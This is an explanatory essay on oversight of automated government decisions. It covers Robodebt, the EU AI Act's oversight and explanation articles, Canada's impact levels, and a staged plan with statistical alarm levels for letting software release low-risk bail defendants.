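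Discounts for prompt payment can discourage people from asking for a human review. Suppose a traffic camera fine is £70, or £35 if paid within two weeks, and a driver who challenges it loses the discount. A challenge makes financial sense only if the chance of winning is above 50 per cent, even before counting the driver's time. Some innocent drivers will pay, so a council can't take a low number of challenges as proof that its cameras are accurate.

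Only some parts of a decision about a benefit debt are suitable for full automation. A system with pay records for each fortnight could safely calculate the debt and close the files of everyone who owes nothing, but it should not decide whether an error was fraud.

To collect the debts, the agency could adapt Estonia's payment order procedure. It would send a proposal with its calculation, and any objection, even without reasons, would stop recovery until the agency had proved the debt. An Estonian debtor can stop a claim just by objecting, whereas the waiter needed payslips to do so under Robodebt. But the agency should give silence less weight than Estonia's procedure does, because it is both the creditor and the decision-maker, and many of the people it writes to are in difficulty. An official should try to reach them before taking anything from their benefits.

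Pretrial detention fails nearly every condition, and a more accurate risk score would improve only the factual basis for the decision. Kentucky's automatic release of some people on minor charges comes much closer to meeting the conditions, because the state's Supreme Court wrote the criteria and nobody goes to jail without seeing a judge. It still doesn't meet them all, since a released defendant may hurt someone, and no court can reverse that harm.

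Favourable decisions should not be wholly exempt from the checklist. The applicant has no reason to appeal, but the decision can still affect other people. In the case of the logging permits, the forest owners got an answer in seconds, while a local association had to go all the way to the Supreme Court to challenge it, and a felled forest takes decades to grow back.

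## Setting safeguards for each kind of system

Before a system handles its first case, someone has to decide what will happen when it is wrong. Many of the usual protections against a bad score depend on an official who reads the file. A decision-making system has no such official, so the agency has to protect people in other ways.

| Question | Decision-support system | Decision-making system |
|---|---|---|
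| **Who answers for an error?** | The official for the judgment, and the agency for the tool, the training and the workload | The agency, through a named senior official who approved the rule |
| **What does the person learn?** | That the official used a tool, what it produced and how it affected the decision | That nobody considered the case, which facts and rule produced the result, and how to object |
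| **How can they contest it?** | At the hearing or on appeal, with access to the tool's inputs | Through a quick review by a person who can suspend the decision, then on appeal |
| **What goes in the log?** | The output, the official's view before and after seeing it, and the reasons | The inputs, the version of the rule, the result, and proof that notice arrived |
| **What does the agency monitor?** | Whether officials notice the tool's errors | The error rate across all decisions, including those nobody contests |
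| **Who can switch it off?** | The official in one case, the agency in all of them | Someone on duty whenever the system is running |

An official should answer only for what they could have found out. A judge makes a mistake by relying on a prior conviction that the defendant's lawyer has just disputed, but has little chance of catching a wrong score without seeing the inputs used to calculate it. When a system decides the case without a person, responsibility must rest with whoever approved the rule it applies. Unless the agency names that person in advance, it can blame the developer's code, and the developer can blame the agency's instructions.

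Notice matters more when there is no hearing. A defendant's lawyer can correct a false record at the hearing, but someone who receives an automatic decision may have only a letter to rely on. If they object, a staff member can often correct the mistake sooner than a tribunal could, as long as that person is allowed to stop enforcement the same day.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose recording the whole chain from the source data to the decision, the action and its effects. In a support system, what the official thought is the hardest part to reconstruct. In a decision-making system, the hardest part is often establishing which version of the program was running. Without knowing the version, the agency can't find the other people affected by a faulty one.

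The agency can monitor automatic decisions by having staff redo a random sample from the original evidence. If 300 such checks find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent. A system that makes a million decisions a year could still make up to 10,000 mistakes at that rate, so the agency would still need its appeals office.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems of both kinds. The current text (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is a weak remedy because it doesn't give a busy official more time or better evidence.

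The article also requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". The safe state depends on what the system decides. An agency can safely stop software that suspends benefits if payments continue, but stopping software that pays benefits could leave people without food unless staff can pay them by hand.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for police and border authorities, even though a false match can put someone in jail. The second reviewer would do more good by checking evidence other than the photographs.

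The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, such as a court or agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, so the deployer has to work out how much its reviewers need. The court that flags 320 of its 1,000 defendants needs 80 hours, or two weeks of one person's work, to spend 15 minutes on each flag. If it can't spare that time, it should either flag fewer people or stop counting the review as a safeguard.

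Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. Deployers must keep automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short for many legal decisions because a defendant may still be awaiting trial by then, so a court should keep the logs until the last possible appeal is over.

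### Helping an official to disagree

The simplest way to stop paperwork from discouraging overrides is to require the same short explanation for accepting a recommendation as for rejecting one. The explanation should mention at least one factor besides the score. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use.

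Officials also need to know how uncertain a score is, because a judge who sees only the score can't tell whether it is based on many past cases or few. Suppose a county released 200 defendants with a score of 5 and police rearrested 60 of them. The report to the judge could give the rearrest rate as 30 per cent, with a plausible range of 24 to 37 per cent. If the county had released only 20 such defendants and police had rearrested six, the rate would be the same but the range would be about 15 to 52 per cent.

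The report should also list what the tool ignores, such as a new job or a victim who lives at the same address.

Recording the official's own view before the score appears is useful outside audits too, because it can protect an official who first reached the right answer and then changed it to match the score. But judges may write less frankly if they expect lawyers to quote their first impressions on appeal. A court could keep these notes for audits and disclose them only when a judge orders it, but it has to set this rule before the first case, because judges won't trust a promise made afterwards.

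The defence needs the tool's inputs before the hearing. For the Public Safety Assessment, these are the results on each of the nine factors and the records behind them, so that a client can point out, for example, that a conviction belongs to someone else. A lawyer also needs to know the threshold, the version of the tool and how often people with the same score have been rearrested locally. A court can avoid the secrecy that Loomis complained of by making disclosure to the defence a condition of buying the software.

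### The reviewer who takes the blame

Even a well-informed reviewer may get the blame for decisions that other people made. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in 2019 as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to take over an aircraft whose condition they didn't understand.

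A custody officer who has a minute to review each file is in a similar position. If an innocent person spends the night in a cell, the form shows the officer's name but not the names of the people who chose the threshold and the workload.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price broaden the objection, arguing that adding a person to an automated process creates a hybrid system with its own ways of failing. They also argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what that human is for. The job might be to correct errors, give reasons, treat the affected person with dignity or just slow the process down. An official needs data and time to correct errors, but one whose job is to listen needs to meet the claimant. The professors recommend that lawmakers specify the role and then regulate the person and the machine as one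 system.

Agencies can also place responsibility on whoever has control. For example, an agency could accept liability for errors that a competent reviewer could not have caught in the time allowed. It could gather evidence by planting false records among the cases. If an office's reviewers catch only 40 per cent of them, the problem is the job rather than one employee. The log should record who set the threshold and how many cases each reviewer had that day.

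Reviewers who can't be blamed may stop trying. An agency can address this risk by still disciplining any reviewer who, according to the log, never opened the files.

### Due process when nobody hears the case

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, described the safeguards that decision-making systems need in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American law traditionally protects people against bad government decisions in two ways. A person facing an individual decision gets notice and a chance to be heard, and the public can comment on many general rules before an agency adopts them. Automation can bypass both protections, because a programmer who translates a statute into code may change its meaning without anyone treating the change as a new rule, and the program then applies it without a hearing. Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had encoded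 more than 900 incorrect rules.

Citron would require agencies to test their software, open the code to inspection, and let the public comment before programmers encode a policy. Each decision would leave an audit trail showing which rules produced it. Officials who hear appeals would have to explain how far they relied on the computer, and this requirement makes the proposal useful for decision-support systems too.

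Good tests use cases whose correct answers were worked out by someone who didn't write the program. They should include amounts just above and below each limit, missing documents, and people whose circumstances change during the year. A single test case with uneven earnings would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt. The published rules should be in ordinary language as well as code, so that a welfare adviser can compare them with the statute.

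When a test or an appeal reveals a fault, the agency has to correct every affected case. Suppose a program uses the wrong income limit for six weeks and wrongly refuses 4,000 people. If 2 per cent of them appeal and all win, 80 people get their money and the other 3,920 don't. An agency that recorded which version of the rules it applied to each claim can find all 4,000 people, reassess their claims and pay them without waiting for them to apply. Staff should check a sample of the corrections, since the repaired program may also have a fault.

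### Canada's four impact levels

Canada has turned many of these ideas into instructions for federal departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses the term "automated decision system" for technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that even a summary prepared for an officer can bring a system within the rules. The department must assess the system's impact, which determines the safeguards. In the 2023 version, the levels work as follows:

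| Level | Typical effect of a decision | Can the system decide alone? | Who must approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | Brief and reversible | Yes | No special approval |
| **II** | Short-term and probably reversible | Yes | No special approval |
| **III** | Lasting and hard to reverse | No | The department's deputy head |
| **IV** | Permanent | No | The Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level, such as testing for bias, monitoring results and telling people how to challenge a decision. Others, including peer review, public notice and staff training, become more demanding at higher levels.

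This is a better starting point than asking only whether a person is involved, because a department can't avoid the rules by having someone sign off on the decision. But the level depends on a questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, which give a raw score of up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, which give up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score.

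A system with 90 risk points has 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department has 62 safeguard points, it can reduce the risk score to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which puts the system at Level II, where it may decide alone. With 61 safeguard points, the department gets no deduction, and a person must still make the final decision. One point on a questionnaire can therefore determine whether a person considers the case, although a wrong decision does the same harm either way.

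Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it rewards departments for not finding out. The directive requires departments to publish the completed assessment, which at least lets outsiders see doubtful answers.

The directive also excludes systems that only automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria. That spares departments a long assessment for a simple age check. But an agency could describe income averaging as a calculation too, and only testing would reveal that it breaks the law. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, so provincial courts and city police would have to adopt similar rules themselves.

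### What an explanation must contain

Testing protects people in general, but someone who has lost a benefit wants to know what happened in their own case. The leading European judgment on this arose after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The credit company later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, so she couldn't tell why she had failed the assessment.

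In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard, because few people could understand it. It may be enough to explain how much the result would have changed with different data.

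The Kentucky defendant with another man's misdemeanour in his file shows why this can work. If a report told him that his new-arrest score would have been lower without the misdemeanour, he would know at once that something was wrong, because he has no such conviction.

But the agency could truthfully state in the same report that his score would have been lower if he were 23 instead of 22. That would tell him nothing useful, and an agency that is allowed to choose which variation to report can choose a harmless one. The agency should list every factor that added points.

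The CJEU also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law may not automatically exclude access when a secret is involved. A criminal court could use the same procedure for a risk tool, although the CJEU was interpreting the GDPR, so its judgment doesn't directly bind police under the Law Enforcement Directive.

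The judgment concerns automated decisions, so it leaves out many people whose cases an official actually decided with help from a tool. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of most listed high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

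The article applies only where other EU laws don't already give the same right, and national law can restrict it. According to a piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the provision will probably have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already gives a similar right. But it could matter a great deal for support systems, since the GDPR's right mostly doesn't cover decisions with real human involvement.

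Much depends on how courts interpret "role". The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that an explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. If an agency writes only that the score was "one of several factors", it has described a role but given the person nothing to dispute.

The article's starting date is also uncertain. Austria's social affairs ministry gave it as 2 August 2026 in a consumer guide (Sozialministerium, 2025), but lawmakers later postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027. An agency could argue that nobody can rely on the article until then. Writing the explanations now would be safer, because staff probably shouldn't defend a decision they can't explain.

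### Three sets of recommendations for courts

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. Those states must ensure that people can get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed", and can complain to a competent authority. That wording avoids most disputes over whether a decision was solely automated. But the convention leaves each state to set the details, such as how many days before a hearing a defendant must receive an AI system's score.

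UNESCO's non-binding guidelines for courts and tribunals, published in December 2025, treat human oversight and the ability to audit a system as basic principles. They advise both court administrations and individual judges. Advising both is helpful because a judge can refuse to rely on an unexplained draft but usually can't rewrite the supplier's contract.

The RAND report by Warren and colleagues is the most specific about when not to use a system. They recommend a presumption against opaque tools in high-stakes work until an agency has shown that it has effective audits, independent oversight and fair results across groups. They say oversight bodies should have legal powers, their own funding and a duty to report every quarter. They also recommend that algorithms never determine guilt, charges or sentences, and that judges disclose in their findings when AI informed the outcome.

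The report is less clear about disclosure to the defence. Its summary recommends full access to the tools and the reasoning, while the detailed recommendation covers only access to information about them. Loomis would have needed full access to test the formula, because his lawyer could then have changed one fact and seen whether the score changed. Information alone would only have let the lawyer read how the tool works.

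These safeguards require skills that many courts and police forces don't have. In *AI in Criminal Justice*, Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight risks being superficial when vendors market directly to under-resourced agencies that can't evaluate tools rigorously. A state could run one audit team for all its counties, since a county with a single courtroom can't run its own.

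### When a bail tool starts releasing people

Suppose a county court gives its judges a risk score and a recommendation, and now wants software to release the lowest-risk defendants automatically. Of every 1,000 people booked, 300 would qualify because they have low scores, no violence flag and a minor charge. Judges currently release 270 of them, usually the next morning, and police rearrest about 5 per cent of those released.

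Before the change, the court needs a statute or court rule that allows release without an individual ruling. It should also publish the release criteria and name the senior judge responsible for them. Even if the supplier hasn't changed the code, the court should treat the tool as a new system, because tests of advice to judges don't cover releases that no judge reviews. Canada's guide takes the same approach to changes in a system's scope or function that could affect decisions.

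The software should then run silently for a few months, recording whom it would release while judges decide as usual. Staff should look most closely at the people it would have released but judges held. If there are 30, staff might find that judges held 12 because of warrants from other counties, ten because the victim lived at the same address, and eight for no reason anyone can identify. The software would then need a better connection to warrant data and a new exclusion for shared addresses. The automatic rule might treat the other eight people more fairly than the judges did.

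If a criminal database is down, the software must send the case to a judge rather than treat a missing record as a clean one.

While introducing automatic release, the court should randomly assign half of eligible defendants to it and half to a judge. The court can then measure whether automatic release leads to more rearrests or missed hearings, and how many hours in jail it saves. Everyone released should get a written hearing date and a telephone number that a person answers.

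The court should start with daytime hours, when someone who can stop the software is on duty. Warren and colleagues describe a similarly gradual start in Texas, where software that checks electronic court filings began with a limited set of cases. It expanded to other cases after it was more accurate than manual review, and it runs only in business hours so that the extra output doesn't overwhelm staff. A wrongly accepted filing is much easier to undo than a wrongful release, so the bail court has more reason to go slowly.

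People who don't qualify for automatic release also need protection. Once the software releases everyone it rates as safe, judges will know that each remaining defendant failed its test. Someone who missed the cut-off by one point may look more dangerous than before, although nothing about them has changed. If judges begin to detain nearly all of these people, the software's result will in effect be the decision, much as SCHUFA's score was. The court should therefore record how often judges release people just above the cut-off, starting well before the software begins releasing anyone.

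**After the change**, the court can check rearrests in batches. If it releases $n$ people and expects a share $p$ to be rearrested within a fixed period, a reasonable alarm level is

$$L=np+2\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

With 300 releases and a rearrest rate of 5 per cent, the court expects 15 rearrests and $L$ is about 22.5, so 23 rearrests trigger the alarm. If the true rate is still 5 per cent, the chance of a false alarm in any batch is about 3 per cent. If the rate has doubled to 10 per cent, the chance of an alarm is over 90 per cent. If it has risen only to 8 per cent, the chance is about 60 per cent, so the court should also look at several batches together.

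Over 12 batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30 per cent. An alarm should therefore pause automatic release and start an investigation, but not permanently end the scheme. The court should also keep sending a few randomly chosen eligible people to judges, so that it can still compare the software with judges.

| Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|
| **Rearrests reach the alarm level** | Send new cases to a judge until staff find the cause |
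| **The software releases someone its own rules exclude** | Stop it, and recheck every release since the last version known to work |
| **Judges release far fewer people just above the cut-off** | Suspend the scheme and review recent detentions in that group |
| **One group's share of releases drops without a change in arrests** | Pause, and check the records and the criteria for that group |
| **The supplier changes the weights or data sources without approval** | Return to judges until the court has repeated its tests |
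| **Nobody on duty can stop the system or explain a release** | Return to judges immediately |

Sooner or later, someone the software released will commit a serious crime. This also happens when judges decide, so one case doesn't prove the rule is bad. The court should investigate whether the release followed the criteria and whether similar cases have become more common. It should announce this policy before launch, because after such a crime it will be under pressure to shut the scheme down regardless of the figures.

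A court can go back to using judges only if enough of them are available. It should therefore keep its old rota for at least the first year, even though it may have automated partly to save the money spent on that rota.
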